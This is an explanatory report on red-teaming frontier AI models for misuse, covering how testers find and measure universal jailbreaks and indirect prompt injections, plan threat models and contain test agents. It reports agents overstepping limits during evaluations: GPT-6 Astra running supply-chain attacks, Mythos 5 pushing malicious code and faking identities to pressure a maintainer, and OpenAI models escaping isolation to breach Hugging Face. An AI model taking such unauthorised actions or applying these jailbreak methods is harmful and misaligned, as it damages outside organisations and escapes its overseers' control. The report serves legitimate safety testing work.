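# Red-teaming AI models for misuse: how it is done, why government testers can fall behind, and how shared standards let others help

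## What red-teaming an AI model means and who does it

Red-teaming an AI model means testing it by acting as an adversary who tries to make it fail or cause harm. Testers do this to learn what someone misusing the model could get out of it and how well its defences hold. Government testers focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, and on the most serious kinds of misuse: biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

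The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a red-teaming exercise in May 2026 at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in London. Four specialists asked a chatbot for help making anthrax as a weapon, and it declined. The team then used its own program to send thousands of automated questions and prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a full set of instructions. The newspaper agreed not to name the system. "We try really hard to get the answers out," said Xander Davies, who leads the red team. His team passes its findings to the chatbot's developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

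The team had found a jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Safeguards are all the measures a company uses to stop misuse, from training a model to refuse requests to banning particular accounts. Some jailbreaks work for only one question. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests to the same model. An attacker with a serious project needs a universal jailbreak, because building a weapon or moving through a company's network takes many steps. When AISI published those results, which cover models released up to October 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

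AISI is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. It has priority access to top models but no power to regulate the companies that make them.

### From war games to language models

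The term "red-teaming" comes from American military war games, in which "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams", according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Computer-security specialists borrowed the word for the now mature practice of having people with offensive hacking skills try to get into a particular building or network to show its owner where the defences are weak.

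AI red teams have adopted cybersecurity's practice of attacking systems more readily than the planning and reporting that go with it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. All the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, but none reported the groundwork cyber teams do first, such as agreeing the terms of the engagement or scanning the target. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, want AI testers to adopt cyber red teams' other practices: a written threat model (who the attacker is, what they want and what they have to work with), rules agreed with the system's owner in advance, and a set procedure for reporting flaws.

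Developers build language models to vary their answers, so a model may refuse a request on one attempt and help with it on the next. A tester therefore has to repeat even simple attempts and report how often they succeed. *AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argues that this does not set AI apart, because all software is unpredictable to some degree. Its example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software killed several patients in the 1980s through a timing fault of a kind that engineers find hard to reproduce. Chance is indeed nothing new in software testing, but a timing fault is an exception in a program that otherwise behaves the same way each time, while a language model's answers normally vary.

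AI systems are also harder to repair than ordinary software, where a programmer can often close a hole with a small change to the code. Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix; researchers have spent more than a decade trying to protect image-recognition software from images altered to fool it, with little progress. Computer security also has problems that can't be fixed, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. For such problems, the industry blocks the attacks it knows of, makes new ones harder and puts several defences in front of the flaw. AI developers now do much the same with jailbreaks.

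Red-teaming an AI model also requires a definition of harm. An intruder who gets into a network without permission has plainly succeeded, but nobody can say whether a tester has "broken" a chatbot until someone has written down what it must not do. Those rules vary with who writes them. CSET observes that a company selling a product may worry about false statements or banned content, whereas a national security body cares mostly about harm on the scale of a society. When AISI attacks a company's safeguards, it counts a jailbreak as successful if it extracts an answer that the company's own policy forbids.

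### What the word covers

People use "red-teaming" for at least three activities. Capability tests measure what a model can do, often with its safeguards switched off. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past those safeguards. A third kind of test checks whether a model misbehaves without being asked to. For instance, in September 2026 AISI published a post under "Red Team" titled *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI had given Astra, an OpenAI model, a simulated cybersecurity exercise to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. Astra did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's planning for Astra also distinguishes between malicious people using the model and the model taking unauthorised action itself. This report covers capability tests and safeguard tests, which both deal with misuse by people.

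A joint British and American assessment from July 2026 shows why a tester needs both. AISI's American counterpart is a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of how their systems could contribute to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

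UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work. The US models were tested with the outer layers of their safeguards switched off, but the public gets them with those layers on. Whether Kimi K3 or the stronger US models pose the greater danger therefore depends on how hard those layers are to bypass, which the capability scores don't measure.

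Safeguard results alone can be just as misleading. A chatbot may give a user a recipe that does not work, and AISI cautions that a model's compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. A model too weak to help with a weapon hardly needs safeguards against weapon-making. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* combines safeguard results, capability results and a threat model into one estimate of uplift, or how much more a person can do with the model than with other available means.

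People disagree about whether capability tests count as red-teaming. In December 2024, CSET held a workshop on AI testing with people from universities, government and companies, most of whom agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods. But CSET notes that some testers disagree, saying the term has come to include safety work in which nobody imitates an attacker. CSET also found the boundary between red-teaming and capability elicitation (testing a system to learn what it can do) particularly unclear.

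Spring and Bawa define AI red-teaming as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems" and treat it as one branch of the software testing that engineers have practised for four decades. Their definition doesn't mention an adversary and, read literally, excludes a developer's own red team. Sinha and colleagues instead treat the imitation of real adversaries as the defining feature. They add that a red team should attack the whole product, including the ordinary software around the model, because real attackers go for the weakest part. They acknowledge that others think AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own centres for reporting flaws and its own reward schemes for finding them, but reply that attackers ignore the distinction. That reply is persuasive when the target is a company's computer system, but less so in a case like the anthrax exercise, where nobody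 breaks into anything and the harm lies in what the user learns.

The most useful definition of red-teaming requires testers to consider an adversary but doesn't specify who employs them. Under this definition, measuring what a particular kind of wrongdoer could accomplish with a model is red-teaming, even with the safeguards off, because the wrongdoer's success depends on how good the model's help is as well as on whether they can get it. Giving a model a chemistry exam without a misuser in mind is ordinary evaluation.

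### The layers of safeguards

The challenges of testing safeguards are easier to understand if we separate the model, which is the trained neural network, from the system, which is the product a company builds around it. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, draws this distinction in its work on access for outside testers.

The innermost safeguard is training the model to refuse certain requests. The next layer is filters, often smaller AI models, that check what a user sends and what the main model is about to send back. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are one example. Beyond these, the company monitors accounts for signs of misuse and bans offenders. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* groups safeguards by purpose. System safeguards prevent people who already have access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep dangerous people off the system,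 and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as new jailbreaks appear.

The layers rarely cover everything equally. A company may build a filter only for biological misuse, leaving other subjects protected only by the trained refusals. AISI has seen models answer some malicious requests without a jailbreak. An attacker may also get past a weaker filter by writing in a language or code that only the main model can interpret. This is one reason a more capable model is not automatically safer. When AISI compared models' scores on a hard science exam with their resistance to attack in a public competition, exam scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company puts into its defences.

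Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lose most of their layers of protection. The user can leave out the filters and easily remove the trained refusals, and the developer cannot patch a copy on somebody else's machine. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers one such model, probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. It never refused on ten longer tasks, whose instructions had it develop working attacks on flawed software but stated no malicious purpose. CAISI tested the model through prompts alone, without removing the refusals, so it describes the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

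The layers also matter in capability testing, because "safeguards off" can mean that some or all of them are disabled. For its comparison with GLM-5.2, CAISI tested US models with their system-level safeguards disabled but their trained refusals still in place. A model that refuses part of a task in such a test will score below its actual capability.

### Who does the testing

Developers see the most because they know how they trained a model, can test unfinished versions, and can follow what real users do with it after release. Outsiders get only part of this information. AISI's researchers, for example, receive none about how the top models are trained and created, according to the New York Times. But developers also have a product to sell, and they decide what to look for and how much to publish. Sunak argued for a public body because companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

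A government body can bring in knowledge that companies lack. AISI recruits partly from the intelligence agencies and works with them on emerging threats. NIST says CAISI coordinates with bodies including the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence community. Governments can also examine models from rival companies, sometimes before the public has access to them. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 for fear of what it could do to the world's networks, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. However, AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

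Outside testers, who belong to neither the developer nor the government, range from university researchers to specialist firms such as Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though the attacks it observed did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Outside testers are also freer to compare developers publicly. AISI wrote its trends report to show general patterns and expressly not to compare developers, whereas the research group FAR.AI published a ranking. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions, measuring the cost of a reliable jailbreak. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks FAR.AI tried, though a team with more time or closer access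 might still get through.

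## Planning a test: threat, access and containment

Red teams can waste a good attack by launching it before anyone has decided what question it should answer. The AI Research Center's *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends starting with the decision the evidence will inform and naming the person who will make it. A company about to release a chatbot needs to know whether the safeguards hold in the product customers will use. A government preparing hospitals and power companies for attack needs to know what the model can do without safeguards, because others will soon offer similar models that have none. In 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A single test designed for both the company and the government probably won't give either the evidence it needs.

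### Threat models

The threat model for a misuse test should state the attacker's skill, time and money as well as the intended harm. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), urges NIST to treat threat modelling as essential because it helps testers decide what to try first.

Suppose testers are worried about a novice who wants to make a dangerous biological agent. In the threat model, this person might have no laboratory training, an ordinary chatbot subscription, a search engine, six months and a few thousand pounds. Each detail determines part of the test. Because the novice has no training, testers have to find out whether a beginner could follow the model's answers and would notice a mistake, as well as asking an expert whether the answers are correct. Because the novice has a search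 engine, testers need a comparison group of beginners who have only that, or they will credit the model with help that anyone can find. Six months is long enough for a project of many steps, so one alarming answer matters less than steady help throughout.

Testers should also design the safeguard test around the novice. Someone with no particular skill at attacking AI systems will use jailbreaks already in circulation, or invent simple ones over a few evenings, so testers should limit themselves to the same methods. They should leave account monitoring on, because the company has many chances to notice when one customer asks suspicious questions for months.

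Basic explanations would add nothing for a microbiologist with a laboratory job and the same aim, so the test should concentrate on the few steps where trained people get stuck, and the comparison group should be biologists with their usual software and journals. The same result can mean different things for the two actors. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* describes an early AISI test in which an Anthropic model with access to bioinformatics tools matched and at times beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. That is worrying in the microbiologist's case, but a novice would hardly know what to do with the output. AISI also got past the model's safeguards in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, which matters more for the novice, who has no other jailbreaks to use.

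A state weapons programme calls for a different test because it can pay people to look for new jailbreaks full time, or avoid the safeguards altogether by running an open-weight model on its own machines. For such cases, IAPS recommends "adversary simulation", in which testers realistically imitate a well-funded, patient and highly motivated attacker. Uplift is hard to estimate here because testers need to know what the programme can do without the model. A government tester's ties to the intelligence agencies help with this.

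Whether a safeguard works also depends on who is trying to get around it. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering was effective, but fine-tuning, or further training of the finished model on new data, could undo it. The filtering would therefore probably stop a novice who can't fine-tune a model, but it might not stop a team with machine-learning skills.

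Time and money matter just as much in cyber tests, where the model often works as an agent, taking many steps on its own with tools such as a command line. An agent allowed to process more text can try more approaches before it stops. AISI and Irregular found that testers need to let agents process a lot of text to see what recent models can do in cyberattacks. A test that stops the agent after £50 of computing will understate the danger from a criminal gang willing to spend £5,000.

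A threat model can mislead testers if they forget that it reflects their own assumptions. A team that has planned only for novices and states will not notice how the AI model could help a disgruntled laboratory technician. Some teams therefore benefit from reserving time for open-ended attacks, with no particular adversary in mind, and adding what they find to the threat model.

### Levels of access

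Testers can reach a model in several ways, and each supports different conclusions. Through the public interface, a tester has the same access as any customer. A successful jailbreak there is strong evidence that the model can be misused, since a real attacker could do the same. A refusal is much weaker evidence of safety, because the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, was trained to refuse or was blocked by a filter, and so can't judge what a new jailbreak would release. The company may also ban the account, which is a useful finding about its monitoring but cuts the test short.

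Switching the safeguards off removes much of this uncertainty. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network on which an agent can practise attacks. Zero Energy has stronger security than an earlier AISI range, and its builders planted no way in. The two Astra models broke through in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Because the safeguards were disabled, the results do not show how the public versions would perform.

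Even with the safeguards off, a test can establish only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a model that completes a task can certainly do at least that much. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy don't show that it lacks the ability, because better tools or a larger budget might have changed the outcome.

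Testers need to disable filters one at a time to answer some questions. Suppose a filter on users' messages and a filter on the model's answers each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same attacks, one in ten does. A tester who sees only the complete product can measure the combined rate, but not how much protection would remain if an attacker bypassed one filter. Testing with each filter disabled in turn shows the other's failure rate and which attacks get past both. IAPS wants developers to choose defences that fail independently, so that one weakness doesn't defeat several layers at once, and testers can't easily check for that with access only to the complete product.

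Testers can also ask how the safeguards are built, including what a filter looks for, which examples the developer trained it on, and what activity leads to a ban. With this knowledge they can target the likely weak points, and so stand in for attackers who have months to find them by trial and error. It is especially useful when the test window is short or the developer limits the number of requests. It also skews the result, because a jailbreak that takes two days with the design documents might take an outsider half a year. Testers should therefore report what they knew as well as how long they needed.

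When testers have too little access, they can easily mistake a gap in the test for a property of the model. They may have tested an earlier version than the one on sale, or one without the web search and file tools that customers get. The AI Research Center advises testers to list anything the developer did not disclose as a limitation, and never to make assumptions about it. This is sound advice, but listing limitations in a report won't stop a company from advertising that the government has tested its product.

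Developers decide how much access to give, and AISI can't compel them. On 25 September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. On 28 September, AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra that it had run before the model's release, so OpenAI had given it some access.

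Developers have good reason to be cautious, because a spy could steal or exploit whatever access a tester holds. Louise Marie Hurel, Elijah Glantz and Daniel Cuthbert studied this risk for RUSI, and Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* summarises their work. Giving outside testers access can expose a company's intellectual property, compromise the model or give state-sponsored hackers a way in, and Hurel calls these risks "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised". Testers who need the deepest access therefore also need the best security, which rules out many small groups.

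### Rules of engagement

Before an attack begins, the testers and the system's owner should agree in writing on what the testers may do. Computer-security specialists call this agreement the rules of engagement. NIST published a template for it in 2008, covering the purpose and scope of the test, the systems the testers may touch, the handling of data, the response to accidents and the people who must sign. For AI, the AI Research Center would add the exact version of the model, its settings, its filters and any connected tools.

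Authorisation has to be specific because much of a red team's work looks like abuse. The testers may need to open several accounts, exceed the normal limit on requests or send thousands of forbidden questions. The written authorisation should specify which of these they may do, and whether they may access live services or other companies' tools.

The AI Research Center says the rules should fix the target, the limits and the standard of evidence, and leave the testers free to choose their methods. This mostly answers the objection that detailed rules make testers predictable, but the limits can still hide a weakness. For instance, if the owner puts the account-recovery process out of bounds, the testers won't find out that a banned user can get back in through it.

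The rules should also name someone with authority to stop the test and list the events that require a halt. Testers may come across personal data, or discover that the test environment is less isolated than they thought. They may also extract one dangerous step of a biological procedure. Without a rule, the individual tester would then have to decide whether to ask for the next step or stop and wait for permission.

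A successful test can leave testers with hazardous material. After the anthrax exercise, AISI's team needed to record enough for the developer to find the fault without letting the instructions spread. The AI Research Center suggests keeping the dangerous material in a restricted annex or a controlled store and publishing a cleaned-up summary. Testers can also publish a hash, a short code computed from a file, to prove later that nobody has altered the original.

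In its paper on outside red-teaming, OpenAI acknowledges that long exposure to disturbing material can harm testers psychologically, and recommends informed consent, fair pay and support. When NIST ran a pilot with 51 red-teamers in the winter of 2024–25, its Research Protections Office reviewed the plans, as it would for a study of human subjects.

Legal protection matters most to testers who have no contract with the developer. AISI works with companies' permission, but a university researcher who jailbreaks a commercial chatbot may be breaking its terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop where many speakers wanted "safe harbours", legal and technical protections for people who test in good faith. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing law on software testing covers security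 research but needs to explicitly cover other kinds of AI harm, such as discrimination and harmful answers. A researcher testing whether a model gives dangerous biological advice could be left unprotected, because getting that advice may not require breaking into a system.

Participants also disagreed about how closely the disclosure of AI flaws can follow practice in computer security. Several speakers wanted to build on that field's established routines for reporting flaws. But Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said he had no such routine for AI models. If a flaw is in a model that hundreds of other companies have built into their products, it isn't clear whom he should tell besides the developer.

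Whoever controls publication can keep a bad result secret. The AI Research Center wants the rules to disclose who chose the testers, who pays them, who may publish and how the parties will settle disagreements. A developer can reasonably ask for time to repair a flaw before attackers read about it, and a fixed delay provides that time. A veto also lets the developer withhold the finding permanently, and readers can't tell how many tests went unpublished.

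### Containing capable agents

Until recently, the main thing that could leak from a misuse test was dangerous text. Agents can also act, and in the summer of 2026 several attacked real organisations while testers were measuring the agents' hacking skills.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one such case from 25 to 28 July. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents open internet access so that they could download the tools a human attacker would use. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused.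 AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 must have gone out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this with nothing left over from earlier runs, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

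The agents used the internet connection that AISI had given them, and none broke out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment that separated it from AISI's other systems. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider it quickly enough. Some of the task prompts were also faulty and implied that the challenge had no solution within the permitted limits. The faulty prompts are only part of the explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

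AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when its general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within about an hour. By then the activity had gone on for three days, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes before it resumed them:

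- It would control internet access closely, and staff would have to justify each decision to grant it.
- It would monitor tests in real time, with the ability to flag or block an action outside the limits.
- It would redesign its tests on the assumption that a capable model may overstep, and check that each task can be solved in the intended way.

On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI had made all three changes, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. AISI calls this the first phase and says the security work continues. In August it had also promised to search its past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, and to arrange an independent review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

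Other organisations lost control of their tests in different ways. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) puts the final count at four compromised services. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cyber test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases it found, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. These models did not have to break out of isolation. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, and the environment was connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*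 (2026). A Meta model also reportedly hacked another company during a test. Sibenco's commentary on the incidents places that case and a second OpenAI incident in Irregular's test environment as well.

Written rules of engagement should prevent misunderstandings like the one at Anthropic by stating who is responsible for the network and who checks it before the first run. They would not have contained OpenAI's models, which got past the controls meant to keep them offline. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, addresses both problems in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). It tells organisations to draw up a threat model that covers how the agent could misuse its tools and permissions, give the agent passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards,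 so telling an agent to leave real people alone would not be enough.

The cybersecurity experts Alspach interviewed suggest going further and testing the strongest models on machines with no outside connection. This would have prevented AISI's incident, but it would also remove the tools and information that a real attacker can download, which could make a model look weaker than it is. Testers can copy some of those tools into the sealed environment beforehand, but they have to guess which ones the agent will need. AISI has chosen to tighten its controls rather than isolate its machines completely, which keeps the tests more realistic but also riskier.

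### Simulated environments

Testers can avoid the risk to outsiders by making the whole environment fictional. AISI did this in its GPT-6 Astra exercise using Petri, a tool in which language models simulate everything the tested model interacts with. When Astra issued a command, another model wrote a plausible response, and the command was never executed. AISI could therefore switch off Astra's cyber filters before the model's release and watch what it attempted without risking harm to anyone.

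In 29.2% of the simulations, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target relies on. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes the model creating fake identities and pushing malicious code into simulated open-source projects. The percentage applies to the scenarios AISI wrote, with the filters off. Ordinary users give Astra different tasks and have the filters on.

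The main doubt about simulation is that a model may behave differently when nothing is real. An invented website may contain contradictions or give responses that are too convenient, and a model that notices might behave better than usual because it is being tested, or worse because nobody can get hurt. Real test environments have a milder form of this problem. In April 2026 AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name, as well as one of its human operators. Even after July's incident, AISI could not say how far Mythos 5 had treated its real targets as part of a fictional exercise.

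Simulation is also a poor way to measure hacking skill. On a cyber range, an attack succeeds only if it works against actual software. In Petri, a language model generates the result, so a useless attack may succeed or one that would have worked may fail. AISI could learn from Petri that Astra would try to attack outsiders, but it needed a range like Zero Energy to learn whether Astra could break into a well-defended network.

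## Running a test: from the first attempt to the retest

A safeguard test starts with a list of requests that the model should refuse and a marking guide describing what a harmful answer to each would contain. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in spring 2026, it used malicious requests that OpenAI supplied. Using a company's own list makes it easy to compare the results with the company's policy, but it limits the test to harms the company has already thought of. In OpenAI's biological tests of the same model, outside experts wrote some of the marking guides.

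Before trying any jailbreaks, testers should run their list of requests on two versions of the model. The normal product will show which requests the model answers without a jailbreak. A version without safeguards will show what a full answer looks like, so testers can later tell whether a jailbroken answer is complete. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions using unprotected models this way to score harmful output precisely.

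### Trying known attacks

The team then tries jailbreaks that already circulate, because they take almost no effort and any attacker could use them too. In one biological test, AISI needed only ten minutes because a publicly known attack still worked.

If the known attacks fail, the model may still be vulnerable to variations on them. Developers read about the same jailbreaks and may have blocked only those particular versions, so a test that stops here mostly measures how well the developer has kept up with published attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers who adapt to a defence have easily beaten defences that had stopped every attack in earlier tests. Testers should therefore vary the known attacks as well as repeat them.

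### Searching for new attacks

To find new jailbreaks, a team can rely on its own experts, automate the search or open it to the public in a competition.

Experts working by hand can notice why an attempt failed and change their approach. Anthropic gave government testers several versions of its models, from unprotected to fully protected, so that they could develop an attack on an undefended model and then adapt it to one defence after another. Experts can also combine different kinds of weaknesses. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and uses a computer for its user. CAISI found two flaws in the ordinary software around the model, but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack on the model itself. The combination let an attacker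 take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The full attack worked about half the time. A team without expertise in both software security and attacking AI models would probably have missed it.

This work takes a lot of skilled people's time. OpenAI's other tests of its biological safeguards in 2025 took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Small expert teams also tend to return to methods that have worked before. OpenAI likes to rehire the same outside red teams because they get to know its safeguards over many launches. That saves time, but a newcomer may try something that none of the regular testers would.

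In an automated search, a program generates attempts, scores the replies and varies the most promising attempts. It can make far more attempts than people can and keep going after the model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company searched for universal jailbreaks using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. Human experts were evidently still needed, because AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its own tests of GPT-5.6, often within hours. AISI could read OpenAI's exact policy and the reasoning of its safety monitor, which an outside attacker can't do, but OpenAI could have given its own search the same information.

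Expert and automated testing work better together. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical paper behind FAR.AI's ranking, compares a random search with one in which experts guided how the program combined attacks. On the two models where the searches found universal jailbreaks, the guided search found roughly ten times as many, and they were more likely to work in several areas of misuse. UK AISI has also developed an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

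The weak point of an automated search is its scoring. If the scorer accepts a fluent but false answer, the search will produce thousands more like it. The search also tries only the kinds of attack its designers allowed for.

Competitions draw on many more people, each with their own ideas. Anthropic finds that public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle attacks that need deep technical knowledge. Prizes can be cheap, but the organisers also have to build the scenarios, pay for the computing and judge many entries. They can't safely give strangers an unprotected model or a guide for marking answers about biological weapons, so competitions are a poor way to test for the most dangerous knowledge.

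### The Gray Swan competition

In late 2025 Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition with AISI and several leading developers, and CAISI helped design the analysis. Participants had to hijack AI agents through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, web page or file. The competition is a good example of what open red-teaming can do. But its success rates don't show how easily someone could get weapons advice from the same models, because the user is the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a misuse test the user is the attacker.

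Dziemian and colleagues describe 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that use tools such as email or shopping services, 15 with coding agents and eight with agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each, the participant could see the agent's conversation so far, knew which harmful action to aim for and controlled one piece of text that the agent would read. The agent then had one turn to respond. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the action and left no sign of it in the final message to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the message. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants wouldn't favour a particular company's model.

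The competition offered $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded, which works out to less than $5 in prize money per successful attack. Participants broke all 13 models, but 8.5% of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. In the main rounds, participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

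The percentages depend partly on how the organisers counted. They included practice attempts that participants never submitted for judging, which lowers the rates. They removed exact duplicates but kept near-copies, so someone with a working attack could add to the total by changing a few words. One person produced 63 successful attacks from a single template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The number of successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants were far from running out of attacks when the competition closed.

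To find out whether attacks carried over between models, the researchers ran 2,679 successful ones against every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but worked 25–64% of the time on more vulnerable models. The sample included only 44 attacks that had beaten Opus, and participants may have adapted some attacks from one model to another during the competition, which would exaggerate how well they transfer. The pattern is still strong enough to guide testing. A team that breaks a well-defended model should try the same attack on weaker ones straight away, and should treat a model's resistance to attacks collected from weaker models as only weak evidence that it is secure.

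The researchers used this pattern to decide what to publish. They released 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model and gave each participating company the attacks on its own models. AISI and CAISI received the full set.

The participants had some advantages over real attackers, who usually can't see an agent's conversation or tools, but a real attacker might be able to adjust the attack over several turns. The organisers also switched off most models' step-by-step reasoning to compare them fairly, so the results may not hold for the same models with reasoning on.

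CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such competitions, unlike a fixed set of test questions, show how well defences hold up against people who keep inventing new attacks. That advantage lasts only if the organisers keep repeating the competition. Gray Swan had held it six times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the developer Reflection.

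An earlier Gray Swan competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also covered misuse. Participants competed for money to make agents produce malicious code and unlawful content, among other things. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), says the institute's agent red-teaming with Gray Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities. That figure probably counts successful attacks, many of which would exploit the same weakness, so a developer would have far fewer weaknesses to fix.

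### Turning one success into a universal jailbreak

Once a jailbreak works on one request, the team tries it on the rest of the list and adjusts it until it works on most of them. Testers should keep some requests back until the end, because a jailbreak adjusted to fit the requests on the list may work on little else.

Testers also need to decide how often a jailbreak must work before they call it universal. FAR.AI's threshold is a success rate above 75% in at least one area of misuse. If each request succeeds 75% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker who needs ten answers in a row and gets one try at each will finish only about 6% of the time. With up to three tries at each, the attacker will finish 85% of the time. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether the company notices the failed attempts and bans the account.

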